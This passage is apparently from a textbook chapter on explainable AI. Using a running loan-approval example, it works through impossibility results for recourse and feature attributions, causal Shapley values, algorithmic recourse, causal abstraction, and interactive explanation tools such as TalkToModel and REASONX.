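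In the theorem, an explanation is an arrow that starts at the applicant's current features. The arrow gives recourse if following it for some distance leads to a good enough result within the applicant's reach. If no such result is within reach, the arrow may point anywhere. The arrow is robust if it changes continuously as the applicant's features change. The theorem states that, for any limit on how far people can move, there is a continuous model for which no explanation method provides both recourse and robustness everywhere.

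Its assumptions are mild. The benefit to the applicant must depend only on the model's outputs before and after the change. It must be possible to start with an unsatisfactory output and reach a satisfactory one. There must also be a line, longer than the distance a person can move, along which people are free to move in both directions.

One feature is enough to show the idea of the proof. Let the model be $f(x) = x^2$, and suppose people want to raise the output by at least 1 and can move up to 2 units. Below $x = -0.75$, only a move to the left works, so the arrow must be negative. Above 0.75, only a move to the right works, so it must be positive. If the arrow varies continuously with $x$, it must be zero somewhere in between. An arrow of length zero indicates no move, even though anyone in that middle range could succeed by moving either way.

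The result also covers counterfactuals, because the difference between the counterfactual and the original input is such an arrow. The closest counterfactual always gives recourse where recourse exists, so it cannot also be robust. In this example, someone at 0.1 would get the advice to move right, and someone at −0.1 to move left. Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority when the two conflict, which seems right, since consistent advice is of little use if it doesn't work.

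The conflict doesn't arise for every model. If the approved cases form a convex region, with no dents or holes, as they do under the loan formula, there is always a single closest approved case under ordinary straight-line distance, and it shifts smoothly as the applicant's details change. For other models, a lender could show every direction of change that leads to approval instead of choosing one, which makes robustness easier to achieve.

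### One attribution, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied a more basic use of attributions, working out how the output would respond if a feature changed. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

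Suppose a lender uses only income, and the baseline is an applicant with an income of 50. Here are two possible models:

- Model A gives a score of 2 × income.
- Model B gives 160 − 2 × income up to an income of 42, and then rises by 3 points per thousand.

Both models give 80 points at an income of 40 and 100 points at 50, so the attribution for an applicant with an income of 40 is −20 in both cases. A small raise would help this applicant under model A but hurt them under model B, and the −20 doesn't show which model the lender uses.

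The theorem generalises this. Take any two ways in which the output might respond to a feature near the applicant's value, and any test that tries to tell them apart using only the attribution. In the worst case the test does no better than a random guess:

$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the second behaviour that the test correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of cases with the first behaviour that it correctly identifies. A coin flip gets 50% for both.

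The theorem assumes that the baseline includes some cases outside the neighbourhood in question, as the income of 50 does here. The set of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Someone who knows that the lender's model is linear can avoid the problem by dividing −20 by −10, the distance from the baseline, to recover the weight of 2.

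A worst-case result doesn't show whether attributions work on the models people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, where the networks may have learned fairly simple functions, but no method worked well on images.

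They recommend running the model on altered inputs instead. For a sufficiently smooth model with ten features of interest, about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of the cases where a small change in those features matters, without false alarms. A counterfactual search also runs the model on altered inputs, so its result can be checked directly.

### What an explanation rules out

Counterfactuals have a version of the same problem, as Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) show in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, which they revised in November 2026. They start with a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ that the model might be, given what the recipient already knows. Learning the prediction narrows the class to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$, and learning the explanation narrows it further to $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$. The explanation is *informative* if, for a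 random sample $S$ of other cases,

$$\Pr\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr) > 0$$

The explanation must have some chance of ruling out a previously possible pattern of predictions on those cases. This is a weak requirement, but common methods fail it when the class of functions is unrestricted.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
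|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions | functions whose gradient is bounded and can't change too fast |
| SHAP | decision trees of any depth | trees of limited depth |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the closest | trees of any depth, all continuous functions | trees of limited depth |
| Strictly closest counterfactual | – | trees of any depth, all continuous functions |

The results assume tabular data that can fall anywhere in the feature space and explanations that are computed exactly. They hold even if the lender is honest and the applicant isn't confused.

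Suppose the lender tells our applicant that savings of $20,000 would have led to approval, with the other figures unchanged. If the model could be a decision tree of any depth, it might approve savings between $19,990 and $20,010 and reject amounts just outside that range, so the applicant has learned the decision only for savings of exactly $20,000. But if the lender adds that savings of $20,000 would score 125, and that a $1,000 change in savings never changes the score by more than 3 points, then any savings within about $1,667 of $20,000 would also score at least 120.

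The strictly closest counterfactual is an exception because no nearer input changes the decision. If savings of 18.3 are the closest approved value, the lender rejects every value between 5 and 18.3. Most practical search methods can't guarantee this because they stop at a good solution without proving that nothing closer exists.

Collecting more explanations doesn't help in the unrestricted case. Günther and colleagues show that their negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, because a complex enough function can satisfy each one within a tiny region and do anything elsewhere. This standard of proof is demanding, however, since a recipient who sees a thousand consistent explanations might reasonably think some functions unlikely without being able to exclude them. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic inference to future work.

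An uninformative counterfactual can still be useful. The applicant who reaches savings of exactly 20 gets the loan if the model and the other figures stay the same, whatever the model does at 19 or 21. The recipient of an attribution can't learn the outcome of a specific alternative from it unless they know the reference case and its output.

### Debugging, changing an outcome and contesting it

A developer looking for mistakes can use attributions as leads. LIME highlighted snow, which suggested what was wrong with the husky classifier, and anyone could then test the suspicion by editing the background. Günther and colleagues accept uninformative explanations for this purpose, since a false lead wastes only some time. Counterfactuals are narrower but give firmer evidence. If changing only an applicant's sex reverses a decision, the model certainly uses sex in that case. But a counterfactual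 that changes only income doesn't show that the model also uses savings, whereas an attribution lists both.

A counterfactual is a better starting point than an attribution for someone who wants a different result next time, because it shows which direction to change a feature and how much change is needed to cross the decision threshold. An attribution leaves out this information, as well as how far the applicant can overshoot or fall short of the suggested change. The lender should state that margin alongside the counterfactual, given cases like the one where 66% credit use works and 55% doesn't.

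Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, distinguish contesting a decision from seeking recourse. Recourse helps a person change their circumstances on the assumption that the decision was correct, while someone who contests a decision believes it was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that neither feature attributions nor counterfactuals provide good enough grounds for contesting a decision. An applicant might learn from LIME that asking for a larger loan would improve their chances, which seems absurd, or from a counterfactual that the lender would approve someone almost identical. Either finding suggests that the model makes a mistake on this applicant or a similar one, but the mistake could be the similar applicant's approval.

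Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that, by the lender's own standards, should overturn a decision: equally good models that disagree about the applicant, incorrect data, and overlooked information that would change the result. An explanation can help an applicant spot incorrect data only by luck. Suppose our applicant has savings of 20, but the lender recorded 5. With the right figure, the score would have been 125. The counterfactual "savings of 18.3" would expose the error, since the applicant already has more than that. But under the MAD-weighted distance, the lender would send the counterfactual "an income of 60", which doesn't reveal the mistake. The attribution of −15 for savings might make the applicant suspicious, but it doesn't show the recorded figure. The simplest remedy is to show applicants the data that the lender used.

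In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) likewise consider counterfactuals an inefficient way to find errors in data or computation. They propose letting people test a limited number of counterfactuals they choose themselves. Our applicant could then enter the correct savings, see the decision change to approval, and send the lender a bank statement.

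## Causal explanations

An applicant who enters an income of 60 on the lender's form learns how the model responds to that entry. An applicant who actually earns more will probably save more too, so the model will receive two new figures instead of one. Researchers call both kinds of result causal explanations, and they use the same name for findings about a network's internal parts. The name therefore covers three different claims:

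- *Causes of the output.* Changing the income entry from 40 to 60, with the other entries fixed, changes the lender's decision.
- *Causes in the world.* Earning more leads this applicant to save more.
- *Causes inside the model.* The output depends on a value that a certain group of neurons computes.

Confusion between the first two explains an apparent disagreement about SHAP. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods measure associations, and become causal only under assumptions about the data that researchers rarely state. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP's usual calculation is already causal. They distinguish a person's real features from the numbers fed into the algorithm. Those numbers cause the output regardless of how the real features are related, so filling in absent features with independent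 draws from the data correctly measures the effect of changing an input.

Their example is a model that reads only the first of two yes-or-no features, which always match in the data. When both are 1, independent draws give the second feature a Shapley value of 0. Drawing only from cases that match the features already present gives the second feature 1/4, even though the model ignores it. Independent draws are therefore better for identifying what causes the model's output, but they don't show how a raise affects someone's savings.

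### A causal graph for the loan

A *structural causal model* represents causes in the world with a graph, whose arrows run from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that has causes in the graph. Background variables stand for everything the graph leaves out. For the loan, the arrows could be:

- income → savings
- income → score
- savings → score
- debt → score

The score keeps its old formula, and savings get an equation of their own:

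$$\text{savings} = 0.2 \times \text{income} + u$$

The personal term $u$ covers other influences on savings, such as rent or gifts from relatives. It averages zero across applicants and is unrelated to income.

An *intervention* replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. Judea Pearl, who developed much of this theory, writes an intervention that sets income to 60 as do(income = 60). Intervening is different from observing. If a lender observes that someone has savings of 5, it can reasonably guess that their income is low. But if a thief reduces someone's savings to 5, their income stays the same.

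Pearl's method for working out what an intervention would do to one particular person has three steps:

1. *Abduction* infers the background terms from the person's data. Our applicant has savings of 5 and an income of 40, so $u$ is 5 − 8 = −3.
2. *Action* sets the new value, here a higher income.
3. *Prediction* recalculates everything that depends on it, keeping $u$ at −3.

Each extra thousand of income now adds 2 points directly and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 points through savings. The applicant is 40 points short, so they need an income increase of 40/2.6 = 15.4, compared with 20 when savings stay fixed. At an income of 55.4, their savings rise to about 8.1 and their score reaches 120.

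### Three attributions of one rejection

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, put interventions of this kind into the Shapley formula. The value of a set $S$ of features becomes the expected output after someone sets those features to the applicant's values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]$$

In the loan example, only two of the eight values change. Setting income to 40 lowers expected savings from 10 to 8, so the score for income alone is 80 + 24 − 10 = 94 instead of 100. The score for income and debt together is 89 instead of 95.

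If income comes before savings in the order, income contributes 94 − 120 = −26 and savings contribute 85 − 94 = −9. If savings come first, they contribute −15. Income then contributes −20, because savings are already fixed and don't change with income. Averaging the two orders gives −23 for income and −12 for savings. Debt contributes −5 in any position.

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, point out that the standard formula splits credit equally between features with identical information, even if one feature completely determines the other. Their asymmetric values drop that requirement and use only the orders in which known causes precede their effects. In the loan example, income must come before savings.

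| Method | Income | Savings | Debt | Part of income's value that passes through savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Shapley values | −20 | −15 | −5 | 0 |
| Causal Shapley values | −23 | −12 | −5 | −3 |
| Asymmetric, income first | −26 | −9 | −5 | −6 |

All three rows add up to −40, and all three are correct because they measure different things. The ordinary values treat the figures as separate entries on a form, which suits an auditor who wants to know how the formula uses each one. The asymmetric values attribute all the effects of income to income, and attribute to savings only the shortfall of 3 from what people with this income usually save, at 3 points per unit. The causal values average over both orders. Heskes and colleagues suggest that people may prefer to blame the root cause when events have a clear order in time, but they didn't test any of these explanations on users.

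One comparison of ordinary, asymmetric and causal Shapley values used a model of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for October 10, 2012, and 6,241 for December 3, 2012. The temperature on both days was about 13°C, which is cool for October but mild for December. The ordinary values explained the two predictions in nearly the same way, mostly by temperature. The asymmetric values emphasized the season, and the causal values gave credit to both temperature and season.

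### Recourse as an intervention

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that a counterfactual shows people where they need to get to but not how to get there. They search for the cheapest action instead of the closest approved application:

$$\min_{a}\ \text{cost}(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h\bigl(x(a)\bigr) = \text{approve}$$

Here $a$ is a set of interventions, $x(a)$ is the person's features after all the consequences of those interventions, and $h$ is the model's decision. The cost covers only the features that the person acts on. Measured in units of income's median absolute deviation, which is 10, our applicant's raise has a cost of 1.54 instead of 2, and the extra savings add nothing to it.

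Advice can also fail when it ignores consequences. In one of the paper's examples, a model recommends a higher site for a rice paddy. The move also lowers the temperature by about 1°C for every 100 metres of elevation, so the predicted yield may not improve. Similarly, if every extra thousand of income led our applicant to borrow another 0.5 and didn't affect savings, a raise of 20 would bring the score only to 110.

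The causal graph also changes which features count as actionable. An ordinary counterfactual search might hold a credit score fixed because a person can't set it directly, but under a causal model the score can still rise after the person pays off a debt. An action can also add to a feature's equation instead of replacing it. For example, if a relative gives the applicant money, the applicant can still save a fifth of any raise, so the gift is added to the savings equation.

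Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera tested their causal approach on 50 rejected people from the German Credit data. Earlier methods recommended actions that required 39% more effort on average when the lender's model was a logistic regression, and 65% more when it was a decision tree. For a 32-year-old man, the earlier approach recommended waiting six years, while the causal one recommended waiting one year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. These reductions in effort assume that the causal graph is right and that the equations, which the researchers fitted by linear regression, correctly describe the effects of people's actions.

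### LEWIS

A single recommended action doesn't show how likely a change is to work for people in general. Galhotra, Pradhan and Salimi (2021), in *Explaining Black-Box Algorithms Using Probabilistic Contrastive Counterfactuals*, estimate such probabilities with a system called LEWIS, named after the philosopher David Lewis. For a better value $x$ and a worse value $x'$ of a feature, its two main scores are

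$$\text{NEC} = \Pr(\text{reject}_{X \leftarrow x'} \mid x, \text{approve}), \qquad \text{SUF} = \Pr(\text{approve}_{X \leftarrow x} \mid x', \text{reject})$$

The subscript marks an intervention. The necessity score is the chance that an approved applicant would have been rejected with the worse value. The sufficiency score is the chance that a rejected applicant would have been approved with the better one. (Mothilal and colleagues used "sufficiency" to mean the chance that a decision stays the same when the other features vary.) In a loan example based on the German Credit data, one rejected applicant, Maeve, would have had a 28% chance of approval if the loan had been for furniture. An approved applicant, Irrfan, would have had a 53% chance of rejection with a worse credit history.

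LEWIS needs a causal graph and data on past inputs and decisions, but not the equations. The graph shows which other variables to adjust for. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants with low savings, 20 with high incomes and 80 with low incomes, and approves 10 of them. Among applicants with high savings, it approves 90% of those with high incomes and 40% of those with low incomes. If the 100 had high savings but kept their incomes, the lender would approve 0.9 × 20 + 0.4 × 80 = 50 of them.

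If extra savings never turn an approval into a rejection, those 50 include the 10 whom the lender already approves. The other 40 come from the 90 rejected applicants, so the sufficiency score is 40/90, or 44%. Without that assumption, the score could be anywhere from 44% to 56%, because some of the 10 might lose their approval and more than 40 of the 90 might gain it.

Leaving out the graph would give a much worse answer, because the effect of income would be attributed to savings. Suppose 70% of people with high savings also have high incomes. The lender then approves 75% of high savers overall, and a naive comparison gives (75 − 10)/90 = 72%.

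LEWIS can also score features that the model doesn't take as input. Galhotra and colleagues cite an online shop that set prices by how far customers lived from competitors' stores. The algorithm didn't use income, but people with lower incomes tended to live further away and paid more.

### When the graph is wrong

Lenders rarely know the true graph, and data on past applicants may not be enough to identify it. Suppose income and savings follow a joint normal distribution, and past applicants with savings of 5 had an average income of 37.5. Three graphs fit these data equally well: income affects savings, as before; savings affect income, for example by paying for training; or something else, such as family background, affects both.

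| Graph | Income | Savings | Debt | Raise needed for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income affects savings | −23 | −12 | −5 | 15.4 |
| A common cause affects both | −20 | −15 | −5 | 20 |
| Savings affect income | −7.5 | −27.5 | −5 | 20 |

The middle columns show causal Shapley values. Under the last graph, setting savings to 5 also lowers expected income by 12.5, so most of the attribution goes to savings. Heskes and colleagues likewise give four graphs that fit identical data but lead to different attributions.

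If the lender advises a raise of 15.4 but the correlation comes from a common cause, the applicant's savings won't rise with their income. Their score will be 110.8, and the lender will reject them again. An ordinary counterfactual ignores causes, but the raise of 20 it advises works under all three graphs, so it is safer here. Ordinary counterfactuals aren't always safer, as the borrower whose debt grew with their income shows.

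Asymmetric Shapley values can change sharply when a user adds a causal arrow that has no effect. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the user then declares that the first feature precedes the second, with a causal effect of zero, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, because the first feature is uninformative until the second is known. The causal Shapley values stay at 1/4.

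Even the correct graph isn't enough to guarantee recourse. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that a guarantee generally requires the true equations, unless the features a person changes have no effects on other features. More data can't remove this limit. Suppose half of all people have high savings in their current job, and half would have high savings in a better-paid one. These could be the same people, or the high and low savers could swap places. A randomised experiment would give identical results in either case, because nobody can observe one person in both jobs at once. But taking the better job would give a low saver high savings only in the second case.

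They therefore average over many possible equations and recommend an action only if the model's expected output clears the threshold by a margin:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[h(x(a))\bigr] \geq 0.5 + \gamma \sqrt{\text{Var}\bigl[h(x(a))\bigr]}$$

Here $h$ is the model's estimated probability that it should approve the loan, and a larger $\gamma$ makes the advice more cautious. They tested this on a simulated loan population with seven variables, whose true equations they knew. The table shows how often each kind of advice led to approval.

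| Equations behind the advice | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted straight lines | 19% | 80% | 94% |
| Fitted curves | 41% | 87% | 92% |
| Average over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The cautious advice required only slightly larger changes. With logistic regression, the average action was 18.0% of a feature's range, compared with 15.4% for the straight-line method. The 19% is a reason not to rely on one fitted causal model, though the other columns show that the harm from doing so depends heavily on the lender's classifier. All the methods had the correct causal graph, so the tests don't show how the cautious version performs when an arrow is missing or reversed.

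Another version predicts the average result for people who share the features that the action leaves unchanged, rather than inferring the applicant's personal term. Without a safety margin, it would recommend an income of 51.9 for our applicant, whose debt is 15, because people with that income save 10.4 on average. But our applicant saves 3 less than average and would score only 111. If the shortfall came from a one-off medical bill, however, the average would be a better guide to next year's savings.

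### Working with part of a graph

Causal discovery algorithms infer causal graphs from data. *Counterfactual Explanations of Black-box Machine Learning Models using Causal Discovery* (2024) uses this approach for credit rating. But Frye and colleagues warn that the performance of such algorithms varies widely. In the loan example above, the data also can't show which of the three graphs is correct.

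A less demanding option uses only the causal knowledge people already have. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000. They assumed only that age, sex, native country and race come before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, accounting for roughly 3% of the model's accuracy. Much of its influence passed through features such as occupation and working hours.

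*shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values. The user groups the features and orders the groups from causes to effects, but doesn't have to order the features within a group. For causal values, the user also states whether a hidden common cause explains the correlations within each group. If so, intervening on one feature doesn't affect the others in its group, whereas it does if the features influence each other instead.

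A lender that puts income and savings in one group avoids deciding which affects the other, but it must still decide whether to attribute their correlation to a common cause. That decision determines whether income is assigned only −20 or also part of the effect of low savings. A partial graph leaves fewer assumptions that could be wrong, but the explanation still depends on them. For recourse, Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest restricting advice to actions whose effects can be worked out from the known part of the graph.

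### Interventions inside a network

Researchers who study a network's internals can test their causal graph directly, because they can set any neuron to any value and run the network again. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start with a hypothesis about the steps of a calculation and then look for the neurons that carry out each step. They test this with an *interchange intervention*, which copies activations from one run into another.

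Suppose the lender uses a network that gives the same scores as the loan formula. A researcher suspects that certain neurons hold 2 × income + 3 × savings, from which later layers subtract debt. This value is 95 for our applicant and 130 for the average one. The researcher runs the network on our applicant but replaces those neurons' activations with those from the average applicant's run. If the hypothesis is right, the score will be 130 − 15 = 115. If the neurons held only 3 × savings, it would be 80 + 30 − 15 = 95.

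In general, the test is whether

$$C^{V \leftarrow b}(a) = N^{L \leftarrow b}(a)$$

where $C$ is the hypothesised calculation, $N$ is the network, and $a$ is the original input. On the left, the intermediate value $V$ comes from a second input $b$. On the right, the activations at location $L$ do. If this holds for every pair of inputs and every intermediate value, the hypothesis is a *causal abstraction* of the network, meaning a simpler calculation with matching causes and effects.

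This is stronger evidence than a *probe* provides. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a concept from a network's activations, and it can succeed by using information that the network never uses. An attribution method does measure an effect on the output, but it gives each location a single score, which doesn't show what value the location holds.

Geiger and colleagues applied the test to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combine words like "every", "no" and "not". For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". A network based on the language model BERT got 88% of the test cases right, and an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The BERT network partly matched a step-by-step logical procedure for comparing the sentences, while the LSTM showed no such structure.

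The method needs full access to the activations, a precise hypothesis and a search over possible locations. A partial match also doesn't show what the network does in the remaining cases. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) later extended the theory to interventions on values spread across several variables, so researchers no longer have to assume that each value has its own neurons.

### Are counterfactual explanations causal?

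Wachter and colleagues designed their counterfactuals to need no knowledge of how the world works. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera therefore argue that "contrastive" would be a better name for these explanations than "counterfactual". "You would have been approved with an income of 60" sounds like a claim about a world in which the applicant earned more, but the calculation holds savings at 5, when they might have been 9 in that world. Yu-Liang Chou and colleagues also argued in a 2022 review that counterfactual methods don't clearly provide causal understanding.

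One reply follows from the distinction that Janzing and colleagues draw. Entering 60 in the income field is a real intervention on the system, and its effect on the output is causal. Measuring that effect doesn't require a causal graph of the applicant's circumstances, because the other fields stay the same. The philosopher Sam Baron (2023) defends a similar view in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*. He applies the theories of Pearl and James Woodward, on which causes are, roughly, things we could manipulate to change their effects, and concludes that standard counterfactual explanations can provide causal understanding, but only within limits.

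This reply works for claims about the model but not for advice to the applicant. A lender could avoid the ambiguity by writing that it would approve an application listing an income of 60, savings of 5 and a debt of 15. That statement is true whatever the causal graph. "Earn 20 more and we will approve you" is a prediction about how a raise would affect the applicant's finances, so the lender needs evidence of that effect before making the promise.

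## Interactive explanations

Even when a lender words a letter carefully, it has to guess what the applicant wants to know. In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed research from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science on how people explain things to one another. He found that why-questions are usually *contrastive*, meaning that people want to know why one thing happened instead of another, though they often leave the alternative unstated. Explanations are also *selective*, because people mention one or two causes out of many. They are *social* too, because the speaker chooses causes to suit what the listener already believes, and the listener asks about whatever is still unclear.

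"Why did you reject me?" can therefore mean different things, depending on whom the applicant is comparing herself with. Compared with the average applicant, she fell short mainly on income. But she may be thinking of her brother, who earns the same as she does and whose application the lender approved because he has more savings. In that case, a letter that lists income first doesn't explain why the lender approved him and rejected her.

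Interactive systems let users clarify what they mean. Depending on the system, users can ask questions, add conditions or correct the model.

### Asking questions

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, describe a program that answers typed questions about a classifier for tabular data. It works like this:

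1. Before any conversation, the program builds a small query language that includes the dataset's feature names. It fills in templates to produce 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and queries, and a language model learns to translate from these.
2. When a user types a question, the language model turns it into a query. The program blocks any word that would make the query ungrammatical.
3. The program runs the query, which might filter the data, change a feature, compute attributions or search for counterfactuals.
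4. It puts the results into a prewritten sentence.

Our applicant could ask, "What if I had another 10 in savings?" The program would change her savings to 15, run the model and report a score of 110, which is still a rejection. If she then asked, "And if I also earned 5 more?", the program would look up the previous change and add the new one, giving 120 and an approval. Because its sentences only report results, the program can't make up a reason. It can still misread the question and correctly answer a different one, but each answer restates which data it covers, so the user can notice the mistake.

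T5, the best language model tested, often made errors in translating questions into queries. It produced exactly the right query for 63.5% of questions about German Credit, 66.4% about COMPAS and 76.8% about diabetes. For questions that combined operations in ways missing from the training examples, the figures were 44.6%, 24.1% and 51.2%. T5 is now very old, and current language models should translate far better.

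A harder problem is choosing which explanation to run. TalkToModel computes several versions of LIME as well as Kernel SHAP, and keeps the one whose top features affect the prediction most when it adds random noise to them:

$$\text{Fudge}(f, x, m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \bigl|f(x) - f(x + \epsilon_n \odot m)\bigr|$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is the input, $\epsilon_n$ is the noise, and $m$ is 1 for the features that receive noise and 0 for the rest. The program adds up this score for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to half the features. For the loan model, adding noise to savings changes the score more than adding the same noise to income, because savings have the larger weight. The rule would therefore select LIME, which ranks savings first, over SHAP, which ranks income first. But the two rankings answer different questions, and the program chooses between them without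 asking the applicant which question she meant.

*Explanation Navigator* (2026) addresses a related mistake, in which users draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. In the paper's interviews, this happened especially often with local feature importance and with ICE plots, which show how one case's prediction changes as one feature varies. For example, an applicant might see that debt contributed only −5 to her score and conclude that debt barely affects anyone's score. The system compares what the user wants to know with what the current explanation covers. If they don't match, it explains why the conclusion doesn't follow and can direct the user to a more suitable explanation.

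Newer systems also let a language model write the answer. *Enhancing XAI Narratives through Multi-Narrative Refinement and Knowledge Distillation* (Giorgi, Silvestri and colleagues, 2025) uses a small model to write three drafts explaining a counterfactual and a second model to merge them. The model must also list each feature's value before and after the change, so that a program can check the list against the real figures. The paper's measures include the share of features listed correctly and, more strictly, the share of explanations whose lists contain no errors. The second can be much lower, since a model that got each of ten features right 95% of the time, independently, would produce a flawless list only about 60% of the time. The prose can still be wrong when the list is flawless. For example, it could correctly report an income of 60 instead of 40 and then add that the lender prefers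 people with steady careers, even though the loan model has no information about careers.

### Adding conditions

An applicant who knows her own circumstances may prefer to give the system limits. State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026), in *REASONX*, present a tool that treats the model, the applicant and the user's conditions all as linear equations and inequalities. It works on decision trees. Each path through a tree is a list of conditions, such as "income at least 45 and savings at least 8", so the tool can look for the closest case that satisfies both a path to approval and everything the user has asked for:

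$$\min_{x'}\ d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad A_j x' \leq b_j, \quad C x' \leq e$$

The inequality $A_j x' \leq b_j$ represents the conditions on path $j$, and $C x' \leq e$ represents the user's conditions. The tool solves this problem separately for each path, so one question can produce several options. Each condition the user adds stays in force until the user withdraws it.

REASONX accepts splits that combine features, so the loan rule counts as a tree with a single split. Suppose the distance is the plain sum of changes, and debt can't go below zero. The conversation might go as follows.

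| The applicant's conditions | Closest approved application (income, savings, debt) |
|---|---|
| None | (40, 18.3, 15) |
| Savings stay at 5 | (60, 5, 15) |
| Savings stay at 5, income at most 50 | no answer |
| Savings at most 10, income at most 50 | (50, 10, 10) |

The first answer is useless to an applicant who can't save more. Once she says so, she gets the income-only answer. She can also ask for the whole set of acceptable applications instead of the closest one. With savings fixed at 5, that set contains every application where 2 × income − debt is at least 105, which shows how much extra income would make up for a larger debt.

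If the tree is the lender's actual model, "no answer" proves that nothing within her limits would work, whereas an ordinary search that finds nothing might have missed an option. If the tree only imitates a neural network or another opaque model, the tool can check its suggestions against the original model, but it can't rule out options that the tree has missed.

REASONX can also search for a case that two models would both approve. If the lender had already trained a replacement model with a weight of 1.9 on income, the applicant could ask what income she would need for both models to approve her with her current savings and debt. The answer is 63.2, though this doesn't guarantee approval by a future model that nobody has supplied.

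State and colleagues compared REASONX with DiCE on census data, using a tree that agreed with the original model on 92.1% of cases. With race and sex held fixed, the closest answers from REASONX were on average 0.067 away from the original case, compared with 0.532 for DiCE at its best setting, and took about 0.05 seconds instead of more than a second. DiCE always found an answer, while REASONX failed in 4% of cases because the tree was an imperfect copy. The comparison favours REASONX somewhat, since DiCE gives up some closeness for diversity, but its speed is still an advantage in a conversation. The tool lacks a way for applicants to use it. Users currently write their conditions in Python, and State and colleagues have yet to test the tool with users.

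### Correcting the model

In *explanatory interactive learning*, people look at an explanation and mark what the model should have ignored. Their feedback changes the model itself, whereas correcting a concept in a bottleneck model changes only one prediction.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, do this by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$\sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\Bigl(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\Bigr)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

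The first term is the usual loss for predicting class $k$ with probability $\hat{y}_{nk}$ when the true label of example $n$ is $y_{nk}$, and the last keeps the weights $\theta_i$ small. In the middle term, which is new, $A_{nd}$ is 1 if a person has marked feature $d$ as irrelevant to example $n$ and 0 otherwise, so the term penalizes the model whenever a small change in a marked feature would alter its output.

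One experiment used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a corner of each image. In the training images, the square's shade indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network learned to rely on the shade and did badly on the test images. A network with the penalty, trained on the same images with the squares marked as irrelevant, had to learn the digits' shapes and recovered most of the lost accuracy. In 2020, Patrick Schramowski and colleagues used similar feedback on networks that were supposed to detect disease in sugar-beet leaves but were relying on the background.

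When income and savings were perfectly correlated, three formulas fitted the loan data equally well. The penalty can tell them apart:

| Formula | Squared gradient for savings |
|---|---|
| 2 × income + 3 × savings − debt | 9 |
| 2.6 × income − debt | 0 |
| 13 × savings − debt | 169 |

If the lender's staff mark savings as irrelevant, the penalty selects the second formula, with no loss of accuracy on past borrowers. The staff's feedback decides between formulas that fit the data equally well, even when that feedback is wrong. If savings do affect repayment, the lender now underrates anyone with unusually high savings for their income and can't detect the error from the old data.

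A model could also avoid the penalty and still base decisions on savings, because the penalty measures gradients only at the training examples. The model's output could jump at a level of savings that no past borrower was near and stay flat at all other levels.

In 2019, Stefano Teso and Kristian Kersting proposed a method that doesn't depend on gradients. When a user marks part of a case as irrelevant, their program adds copies of the case to the training data, changing that part but keeping the label. For the loan model, it would add copies of the same borrower with savings of 0, 10 and 30, all with the same repayment record. The method works for any kind of model, but it may require many copies to cover the possible values.

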